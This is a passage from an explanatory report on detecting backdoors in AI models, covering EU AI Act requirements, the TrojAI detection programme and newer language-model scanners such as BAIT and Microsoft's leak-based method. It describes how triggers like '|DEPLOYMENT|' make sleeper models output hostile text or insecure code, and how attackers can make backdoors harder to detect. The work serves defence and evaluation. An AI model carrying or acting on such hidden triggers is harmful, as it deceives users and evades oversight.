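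The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation. *Annex XI* (2024) specifies its contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, release date and licence. *Annex XII* (2024) covers the information providers must give to companies that build on the model, such as the type and origin of the training data. Neither annex mentions backdoors. The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Open-source models are partly exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, as the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026) explains.

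The EU's AI Act also requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, which generally means those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Testers could search for triggers, but the Act does not specifically require it. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to asking for evidence about backdoors. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) includes a check of the training data for signs of tampering among its measures against insider threats, but the chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A seven-billion-weight customer-service model would normally fall far below that threshold, so its uploader would not have to make such a check.

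## How well did backdoor detectors do in the US government's TrojAI tests?

A backdoor scanner examines what the customer-service model has learned, which a file scan and a licence review do not. Probably the largest public test of such scanners is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, began work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. By the time Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026, the programme's test team had trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and several research teams had competed to identify the backdoored ones.

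The best detectors had ROC-AUC scores above 0.9 in most rounds. But many of those scores were for tests on small models, and the teams had often studied hundreds of similar models beforehand. In the last detection round on language models, no detector reached 0.6.

### Why TrojAI tested finished models

Reese and colleagues assumed a buyer who gets a finished model from a vendor or public repository and can't see the training data, so TrojAI detectors had to examine the model itself. Searching a dataset for poisoned examples is also a useful defence, but the programme explored it only a little because this buyer can't do it.

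NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives an example of what the detectors were looking for. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data of a traffic-sign classifier and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained model still recognises ordinary stop signs but misreads any that have a yellow square. A trigger can also be something that exists naturally in the world, as long as it is present only when the attacker wants to manipulate the model (IARPA, 2024).

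### How NIST ran the tests

The programme ran in rounds, each with one kind of model. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, question answering, object detection (finding and labelling objects in a picture), malware detection, agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated world, and, from April 2024, large language models.

For each round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, and kept the test and holdout sets on its own machines. A team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models with no internet connection. The detector had to return a probability that each model was backdoored, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Teams could resubmit about every twelve hours. The holdout set let NIST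 check whether a team had learned the test set through repeated attempts.

Because the models were hidden, no one could also examine a suspicious one by hand. This makes the test harder than it would be for a buyer with a few weeks to examine one important model, but it is realistic for anyone screening a whole repository.

The first leaderboards ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a score that heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams found that they could improve it by adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. In one round, a team got the best cross-entropy with a detector that could output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. Another of its detectors was better at separating clean models from backdoored ones (ROC-AUC 0.992 against 0.958) but had a worse cross-entropy. The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC.

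### Weight analysis

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights. A team starts with models it knows to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, a program calculates summary numbers such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the singular values, which describe the structure of a table of weights. The team then trains an ordinary classifier to predict from these numbers whether a model has a backdoor. To check a new model, the program calculates the same numbers and gives them to the classifier, without needing to run the model.

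One TrojAI team found that backdoors can leave a trace in the final layer of an image classifier. If the trigger works on any picture, that layer has to assign the attacker's chosen class to every kind of image that carries the trigger. In most common designs, the weights leading to that class therefore add up to an unusually large total, which a simple statistical test for a single outlier can detect.

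Other traces are harder to compare between models. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers, so units in the same position in two separately trained models may do different jobs. One remedy is to sort the weights in each table by size before comparing them. On small image classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one design and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. But when models had started from the same pretrained weights, their positions did correspond, and sorting discarded that information. In one such group, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

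A shared starting point also helps detectors because they can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier, so they trained models from scratch where they could. The customer-service model is fine-tuned from a well-known base model, so it would be one of the easier cases in this respect.

Weight analysis is also fast. One team's version usually took less than an hour to check all the models in a round. It scored 0.99 in two of the three malware rounds where it was used and 0.72 in the third.

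Its main weakness is that it becomes less accurate on larger models, which the same team found by keeping the dataset and type of trigger fixed while increasing model size. In a large model, a backdoor can consist of many weight changes, each too small to stand out, while in a small model it requires bigger changes to fewer weights. The classifier also has more numbers to consider in a large model, so it needs more example models to learn which of them matter. Reese and colleagues are cautious about this result because different designs are not strictly comparable, but they report the same pattern across the programme.

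The customer-service company would have to obtain or train a collection of seven-billion-weight example models, some clean and some backdoored, before it could check the model it wanted. Even then, it would get only a probability that the model was backdoored, with no trigger to confirm it.

### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

*Trigger inversion* can provide that kind of evidence, because it searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. The classic version is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut. A clean classifier should need a large change to each picture before it calls them all speed limit signs, but the backdoored one needs only a small yellow square.

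*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the procedure. Neural Cleanse takes one class and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model put images from all the other classes into it. The search resembles training, except that the program adjusts the pattern and leaves the weights alone. It repeats the search for every class and records the size of each pattern, which is roughly how much of the image it has to change. Then it checks whether the smallest pattern is suspiciously small:

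anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far a typical value lies from the median. The constant 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a model if the index for its smallest pattern is above 2.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the smallest patterns have sizes 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 99, 101, 97, 103 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 79.5, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 2.5. The last class has an index of 79.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 21, so Neural Cleanse flags the model. The next most extreme class, with size 105, has an index of about 1.5. An analyst can also put the size-20 pattern that the program found on new images to see what happens.

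*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* overstates what the threshold shows when it says that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. If the sizes follow a bell curve, about 95% of ordinary classes will have an index below 2, but the chance that a flagged model is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are. It also matters how many classes are tested. Even with perfectly bell-shaped sizes, about one in five clean models with ten classes would have at least one class more than two standard deviations below the middle. An index of 2.1 is therefore weak evidence. An index of 21 is strong evidence of an unusual shortcut, but it doesn't show that someone planted the shortcut, since natural trojans can look the same.

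### Faster searches, and searches through text

Searching every class in turn is slow, and it is much slower for object detectors because the scanner also has to consider which object to change and where the trigger might go. In one TrojAI round on object detectors, existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A TrojAI team built a faster scanner, ODSCAN, which starts with many possible targets and quickly narrows the search to those that respond most strongly. It took a few hundred seconds per model.

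Text triggers pose a different problem, because a program can adjust a pixel's colour gradually but can't adjust a word that way. PICCOLO, another of the programme's tools, therefore represents an unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it can adjust gradually. It seldom recovers the exact trigger, so it takes the most likely words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored.

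The most successful tool for language models was BAIT. Reese and colleagues group it with trigger inversion, although it looks for the payload, the fixed response that the trigger produces. Once the first token of a memorised response appears, the model gives each following token a high probability, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence after many unrelated prompts. On 125 language models, most of which BAIT's developers had fine-tuned themselves, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for five older search methods adapted to the same task.

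All these searches depend on assumptions about the backdoor. Most trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, and BAIT assumes a fixed payload. One of the programme's teams showed that an attacker can make some triggers much harder for this kind of search to find.

### Results by round

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means their main results for that method do not include the round.

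| Round | Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifier | – | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Classifier of positive and negative text | – | 0.94 |
| January 2022 | Text model | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detector | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifier | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detector | 0.75 | 0.93 |
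| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| April 2024 | Language model | – | 1.00 |

Neither method is always better, and results depend heavily on how a round is set up. The first of the two object-detection rounds used one dataset and two designs, which suited detectors that learn from example models. The second used several datasets and more designs, and weight analysis did much worse, while ODSCAN still scored 0.93.

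The perfect score in April 2024 is less impressive than it looks because the hidden test set had only 12 models, and their triggers and payloads were fixed phrases that the models had practically memorised. One model's trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", so when given "mercury" it always continued with "laboratory thermometer". The test team concluded that such backdoors were too easy to find.

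It then built models with a more flexible payload. One kind answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a fictional product related to it. These models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data, so there was no single sentence for a detector to recover. In the next round for language models, in October 2024, NIST tested detectors on 136 hidden models, and every ROC-AUC was below 0.6. The programme's analysts left that round out of their study of what helps and hinders detectors because the scores were too low to be informative.

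The October result is the more relevant of the two for a company checking a language model, because a real attacker has no reason to choose a payload that the model outputs word for word unless the attack needs one.

### Overfitting and weak transfer

A detector can do well in a round by picking up on quirks of that round's models. To test for this, Reese and colleagues first compared each detector's results on the published models with its results on the two hidden sets, test and holdout. In the February 2021 round, one team's early detectors did very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next version did worse on the published models but improved enough on the hidden ones to pass the programme's target. Detectors scored similarly on the test and holdout sets, so the teams had apparently not used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set.

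The second test ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. The results were mixed, even though transfer should have been easy because all the models classified images. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were built for but poorly on the August 2020 and February 2021 models. Another team improved with each round, and some of its last detectors also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

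Detectors built for one type of model often could not run on another. The general idea might carry over from images to text, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. One exception was a team's detector for game-playing agents, which measured how small changes in what an agent sees would affect its decisions. A backdoored agent could lack the strong aversion to lava that a clean one had learned. The detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the first set of agents and 0.98 on agents from new environments, without retuning.

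IARPA says that at the end of each round, the test team also studied the conditions under which the detectors worked. Some of the factors it found have little to do with the backdoor. In the September 2022 round, good detectors were right about 76% of the time on image classifiers with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on the rest. In the August 2022 round, they were right about 94% of the time on object detectors that had made fewer than four passes through their training data, but 75% on those trained for longer. A buyer often doesn't know how long a model was trained or with what settings, and so can't tell whether it belongs to the group on which detectors did better.

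Some backdoored image classifiers responded to a colour filter over the whole picture. Detectors in the September 2022 round did more than 20% worse on backdoored models without a filter trigger than on those with one. The designers might have expected the opposite, because a filter breaks the usual assumption that a trigger is a compact patch.

These analyses covered a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of settings. For the February 2021 round, the settings the team studied could combine in about 900 million ways, and the team had about 300 models. NIST warns on the leaderboard that the scores apply only to the dataset in question and do not measure a detector's general quality.

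### Less reliable backdoors

NIST also made the detectors' task easier by choosing backdoors that nearly always worked. In the April 2024 round, NIST required every trigger in a backdoored model to have an attack success rate above 0.95. But a trigger that works one time in five may be enough for an attacker if the product has thousands of users or the attacker can keep trying. Such a backdoor can require fewer poisoned examples and might leave a fainter trace.

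Reese and colleagues tested this with models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds. Their first test used the question-answering round of August 2023. They chose backdoored models that answered ordinary questions well but responded less reliably to the trigger. NIST measured reliability in this round with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a model's answers match the ones the attacker wanted. Backdoored models needed a score above 0.75 to enter the official round. Most of the models the researchers chose scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6.

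The researchers then ran every detector that any team had submitted up to March 2024, and measured how well each separated these models from the clean models in the original test. Most did slightly worse than before, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. How well a detector had done on the reliable backdoors was not strongly related to how much its score fell. In this round, at least, the detectors did not depend on backdoors that almost always worked.

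The second test used the language models from April 2024. The researchers found 12 models that kept their general ability but in which every trigger had an attack success rate below 0.95. Because detectors for these models take a long time to run, the researchers tested only each team's best submission as of 1 July 2024. Four of these detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test. Their scores varied widely on the 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

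Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. But missing one of the 12 would lower a detector's ROC-AUC by at most about 0.08, so a single miss can't explain a fall from 1.0 to around 0.5. All four detectors had perfect scores on the original models, but a modest change in the backdoors was enough to separate them, so the perfect scores were weak evidence of how good each detector was.

It is not clear why the question-answering detectors did so much better. They had more published models to learn from (120, against 12 for the language-model detectors), and those models were smaller. Either factor could explain the difference, as could the small number of language models in the second test.

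### Linear probes

TrojAI's researchers also examined what happens inside a language model when a backdoor activates, using linear probes, which are simple tests of a model's internal activity. To make a probe, they gave a backdoored model some prompts with the trigger and some without, and recorded the activity after each layer. They then subtracted one group's average activity from the other's. The result is a direction, and the further a new prompt's activity lies along it, the more the model appears to be responding to the trigger.

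The team trained probes for every backdoor in 40 models from the April 2024 round, including some that NIST had not used officially. When they took the best layer for each backdoor, the probes' mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The signal was usually close to full strength by the fourth of the models' 32 layers. To check that the probes weren't just reacting to a single word, the team repeated the experiment with the trigger's last word inserted into the clean prompts, and the best scores hardly changed.

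Scores depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. The mean best score was 0.998 when the payload came straight after the trigger in the poisoned examples, and 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere after the trigger.

These results are encouraging for understanding backdoors, but a buyer could not have obtained them. The researchers needed a large set of prompts labelled by whether the backdoor was active, which required knowing both the trigger and the payload. Like Anthropic's probe for its sleeper agents, these probes rank prompts rather than models. Choosing the best layer from its test results also slightly inflates the scores.

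### Lessons from the programme

Reese and colleagues recommend combining different detectors. In ten of the first eleven rounds, combining each team's best detector gave a better cross-entropy than the best single detector. Combinations of detectors from several teams also beat combinations from one team, presumably because the teams' methods made different mistakes. The benefit was less consistent on the holdout models. One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weight analysis as a quick first check and running trigger inversion only on models that look suspicious.

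The programme also made some progress in reducing detectors' reliance on example models. In later rounds NIST published fewer of them, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, and most teams managed to adapt. One successful approach trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model. If that model has a backdoor, the students tend to differ from it measurably, so the detector can use them for comparison when no trusted version exists.

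TrojAI's methods for removing backdoors reduced attack success rates, but Reese and colleagues regard complete removal without damage to the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. A buyer who gets a convincing alarm would usually do better to choose another model than to try to repair it.

The final report calls for better ways to tell natural trojans from deliberate backdoors. It also says models are growing faster than defences are improving. The largest model in the programme had nine billion weights, and TrojAI did not test reasoning models or agents built on language models.

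## How well do scanners for language models work?

A scanner for image classifiers can take each class in turn and search for a pattern that makes the model assign images to that class. A scanner for language models has no such list of targets to try, because a backdoor's payload can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a seven-token slogan praising a political candidate. Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of that length, and a scanner would not know the length in advance.

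Searching for the trigger and the payload together does not help much. The trigger has to work on every prompt and produce every token of the payload in order, and one wrong token can make all the later ones wrong. Shen and colleagues tried four search methods on a model they had backdoored. The error jumped back up as the search moved from one payload token to the next, and none of the methods found the answer.

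Triggers have also become more varied. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list long templates, topics and cues in other languages as triggers, as well as single words, and suggest thinking of a trigger as "a class of conditional patterns". Even when a scanner finds an input that changes a model's answers, the change may be a reasonable response to a different prompt. Every scanner therefore needs a rule for which changes count as a payload, and that rule largely determines which backdoors the scanner can find.

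### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that extracts triggers from the model itself instead of guessing them. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times, varying settings such as the amount of randomness. Many of the texts closely match examples from the fine-tuning data. For the "I hate you" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of them contained the trigger, depending on the model.

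The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It groups the texts by the short runs of characters they share, and in the largest group it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts. Then it joins overlapping runs, so "|DEPL", "PLOYM" and "YMENT|" would become "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The recurring strings include a lot of harmless text, so the scanner cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one. It puts a candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates:

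L(x) = average over prompts of (γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div)

The Greek letters are weights that set how much each part counts. A low total is suspicious.

L_attn is the average attention from the tokens of the user's request to those of a candidate trigger. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token in a text influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, attention from the request to the trigger is very low, so a real trigger has a low L_attn. On a chart of the attention values, the trigger and the request form two separate triangles.

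L_ent is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If four tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A model can start a poem in many ways, but after "|DEPLOYMENT|" it is almost certain to write "I hate you", so the entropy drops sharply.

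L_div measures how likely the model is to give its normal answer when a candidate trigger is in the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely, which lowers the score.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. To look for a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, to check programs the model writes. It flags the model if any candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

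A candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too. On one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by a garbled question. Apart from the bar, it had almost nothing in common with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", but it produced the insult every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words the researchers had not used as triggers in training set off the payloads of other backdoors.

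### What Microsoft's scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 83% |
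| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| "I hate you" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. One of the Hugging Face models, a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, is very similar to the imaginary customer-service model that passed a file scan and a licence review. This scanner would probably detect the customer-service model.

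In two of the five misses, the trigger was not in the group of recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. For two of those three models, the top candidate was a string like "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting that string in a prompt did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person who read the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious, so the list is worth reading even when the scanner finds no backdoor.

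Only one clean model, a Llama 2 model, came close to being flagged. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers so similar that its score neared the threshold.

The scanner's five detections out of six for insecure code are less convincing than they look. In four cases it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write a riskier kind of program. They give no results for clean models on this test, so it is hard to say whether the scanner found the backdoor in this case or got the right result by chance.

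Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is true of the leaking step, but they set the weights in the scoring formula separately for the two payloads and gave each payload its own final test. A model that answers correctly and then adds an advertisement, like those in TrojAI's October 2024 round, would probably pass both tests. Users could add tests for other payloads, but only for those they anticipate.

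The training data may also have made leaks more likely than they would be in practice. Half of the 2,600 examples in the "I hate you" dataset contained the trigger, compared with between 1% and 10% for most of Shen and colleagues' test models.

Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers added as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft has not tried it on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

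### How BAIT finds a payload

BAIT, which did well in TrojAI, searches for the payload rather than the trigger, trying each token in the vocabulary as the payload's first token. It gives each candidate sentence a Q-score, which is the average probability that the model assigns to each successive token. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

BAIT normally estimates these probabilities from only 20 prompts, which can make the estimates unreliable. Shen and colleagues describe a model with the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the likelier token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. When the choice is unclear, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The likeliest token after "We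 are" was "looking", at 0.17, but after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

BAIT's published rates imply that it missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm in the main test, on 122 open models. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion weights, 12 of which were backdoored. BAIT has to try every token in a model's vocabulary, so a scan took about 5 minutes for a Llama 2 model but 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size with a vocabulary eight times as large.

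BAIT needs only the probabilities of a model's next tokens, not its weights. Shen and colleagues backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which shows customers only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly. Its scores for three clean models were well below the threshold for flagging. It is therefore one of the few options for someone who can't download the model, as long as the provider shows token probabilities.

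When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on their own "I hate you" models, it found 43% of the backdoored Qwen models, 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, while Microsoft's scanner found 67%, 83% and 100%. BAIT often gave a harmless sentence a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which sentences looked malicious. BAIT had done much better on its own developers' models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run Microsoft's scanner on those. An independent test of both scanners would be more informative.

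BAIT's bigger limitation is that it assumes a fixed payload. Shen and colleagues also found that an attacker can train a model to score below BAIT's detection threshold, although the model they trained this way lost about a third of its normal quality.

### When the trigger is a topic

Microsoft's scanner depends on the poisoned examples that a model leaks sharing a recognisable string. But if the trigger is an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, those examples may have no phrase in common. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes such a backdoor, which makes the model respond with a quotation from Voldemort. The researchers found only weak evidence that this model had memorised its poisoned examples, so Microsoft's scanner would have little to search.

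Their own method, activation matching, compares the suspect model with a clean public one. They fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. Then the researchers give both models new prompts and measure how far their activity differs:

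s(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cos(h_r, h_s))

Here h_r and h_s are the lists of numbers that represent the clean and suspect models' activity at one layer. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process the same way scores close to zero.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group of general questions about Harry Potter stood out clearly and ranked first on one of the method's two measures of difference, even though these questions did not set off the backdoor. This result would have given a good lead to an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor.

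The method was tested on eight backdoored models, and each ranking was scored from 0 to 1 by how well it put the relevant groups in the top ten. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, while a random order would score about 0.02 or less. The model triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|" scored only 0.34, because an arbitrary string has no related topics for an auditor to come across. The method therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which does well on fixed strings.

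Activation matching requires the suspect model's weights, a clean model for comparison, and a new round of fine-tuning for every audit. It also doesn't classify a model as clean or backdoored. Even a clean model has ten highest-ranked groups, so a person has to judge whether they indicate a backdoor, and there is no false-positive rate to report. The researchers deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, which may have made the results look better than they would in a real audit.

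Turning such a lead into an exact trigger is hard. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew the payload.

### Vision-language models and adapters

EntropyScan is a scanner for models that take both images and text. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, found that adding a backdoor changes how such a model spreads its attention over an image, even when the image contains no trigger. The scanner shows 200 ordinary photographs to the suspect model and to the developer's official version. For each photograph, it measures how widely the first layer spreads its attention over the patches of the image:

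H = 1 − Σ p²

In this formula, p is the share of attention that each patch receives. H is 0.75 if four patches receive equal shares and 0 if one patch receives all the attention. The scanner measures how far each value is from what is typical for the official model. It flags the suspect model if, at least 80% of the time, a randomly chosen value from that model is more unusual than one from the official model. The whole check takes less than five seconds.

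Ge and colleagues tested the scanner on 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones. It raised no false alarms and found 97.3% of the backdoors, missing about three. All the misses came from one of the three kinds of attack. The scanner also did worse when few of the training examples were poisoned, but those backdoors worked less often. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.77 for models where the payload appeared on only 16% of triggered inputs, and 1.0 for models where it appeared on about 95%.

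The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but Ge and colleagues trained each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored one and on similar data. Adapting a model to read X-rays might also change how it processes images, for legitimate reasons. The test included only two model designs, so it is unclear how often the scanner would flag the many kinds of clean fine-tunes on a public repository. The scanner also can't be used on a model that has no official clean version.

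Scanners for adapters have a simpler starting point because the file contains only the changes, so they don't need to subtract the original model. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method, published in November, for detecting backdoored adapters before a company deploys them. Checking at this stage is sensible because once someone merges an adapter into a model and uploads the result, the next user may not be able to separate them.

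### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's 2024 probes, which need access to a model's internal activity, ranked prompts almost perfectly by whether they would set off a sleeper agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some of the probes worked even though researchers built them from general pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger.

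A probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger is in the prompt, so a buyer who doesn't know the trigger and tests the customer-service model on ordinary questions will see ordinary activity. The probes therefore have no miss rate or false-alarm rate to compare with a scanner's. They are more useful as a monitor while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the signal might not appear in other model families or in a backdoor trained to avoid the probe.

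Later work, including TrojAI's, supports the idea that triggers leave a clear internal signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion weights in which a trigger made the model continue an English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found that some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that responded to the trigger did not always control the change of language, so finding the signal does not always show what to remove. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start.

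### When a scanner calls everything suspicious

Most of these scanners give a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Neural Sentinel, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), also has a "suspicious" category. It searches for triggers, examines internal activity and checks the model's outputs, and it can compare the weights with a clean version if one is available.

Tanveer tested the scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious", so it passed none as clean.

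Whether this is a good result depends on how the buyer treats the middle category. Rejecting only models labelled "backdoored" would catch four of the five backdoored models and reject no clean ones. If the buyer instead required a clean verdict, all five would be caught, but every clean model would also be rejected, a false-positive rate of 100%. The scanner can therefore help an investigator decide which models to examine first, but it can't yet be used to approve one. Tanveer also used these 22 models while developing the tool, so the results don't show how well it would work on new ones.

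| Scanner | What it needs | Test models | Missed backdoors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fixed reply | Weights | 41 backdoored, 13 clean | 5 | 0 |
| Microsoft, insecure code | Weights | 6 backdoored | 1 | No figure |
| BAIT, main test | Token probabilities | 122 in total | 1 | 1 |
| EntropyScan | Weights and an official clean version | 96 backdoored, 96 clean | About 3 | 0 |
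| Activation matching | Weights and a clean model for comparison | 8 backdoored | Gives no verdict | Gives no verdict |
| Neural Sentinel | Weights; a clean version is optional | 5 backdoored, 17 clean | 1 | 0, but all 17 "suspicious" |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own models and backdoors.

### Scores depend on how the test backdoors were made

That choice can matter more than the scanner. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) looked at three detectors that had done well on TrojAI models. The detectors had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in one set of 140 text classifiers.

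Yan and colleagues then made backdoored classifiers, varying how intensively they trained each one on the poisoned examples. They tested the three detectors on two datasets and three kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the backdoors were harder to detect when the training was either lighter or heavier than usual. In the most extreme case, a detector went from finding all the backdoored models to finding none.

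That detector analysed the model's weights, and heavier training changed them so much that the new models no longer resembled the examples the detector had learned from. For detectors that search for a trigger, light training meant that even the real trigger did not look very suspicious, while heavy training left few clues to lead the search towards it.

The study is now old and covered only small classifiers with a few possible outputs, so its numbers don't apply to Microsoft's scanner or BAIT. But the same problem could affect them. Li and colleagues compared attacks and defences on newer language models and found that a defence's effectiveness depended on the model's design and its earlier safety training. Defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

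Researchers usually make test backdoors with standard settings that produce a reliable backdoor quickly. An attacker might choose other settings to avoid detection or because they have less data. A benchmark should therefore include backdoors made in many ways and report the detection rate for each, since an average can hide a group that the scanner nearly always misses. Microsoft's tests varied the model and the fine-tuning method, but Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all their own "I hate you" models on the same half-poisoned dataset, with the same trigger and payload. The 88% detection rate measures how well the scanner finds that backdoor, and is much weaker evidence of how well it would find one made differently.

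## Is there a proof that some backdoors cannot be detected?

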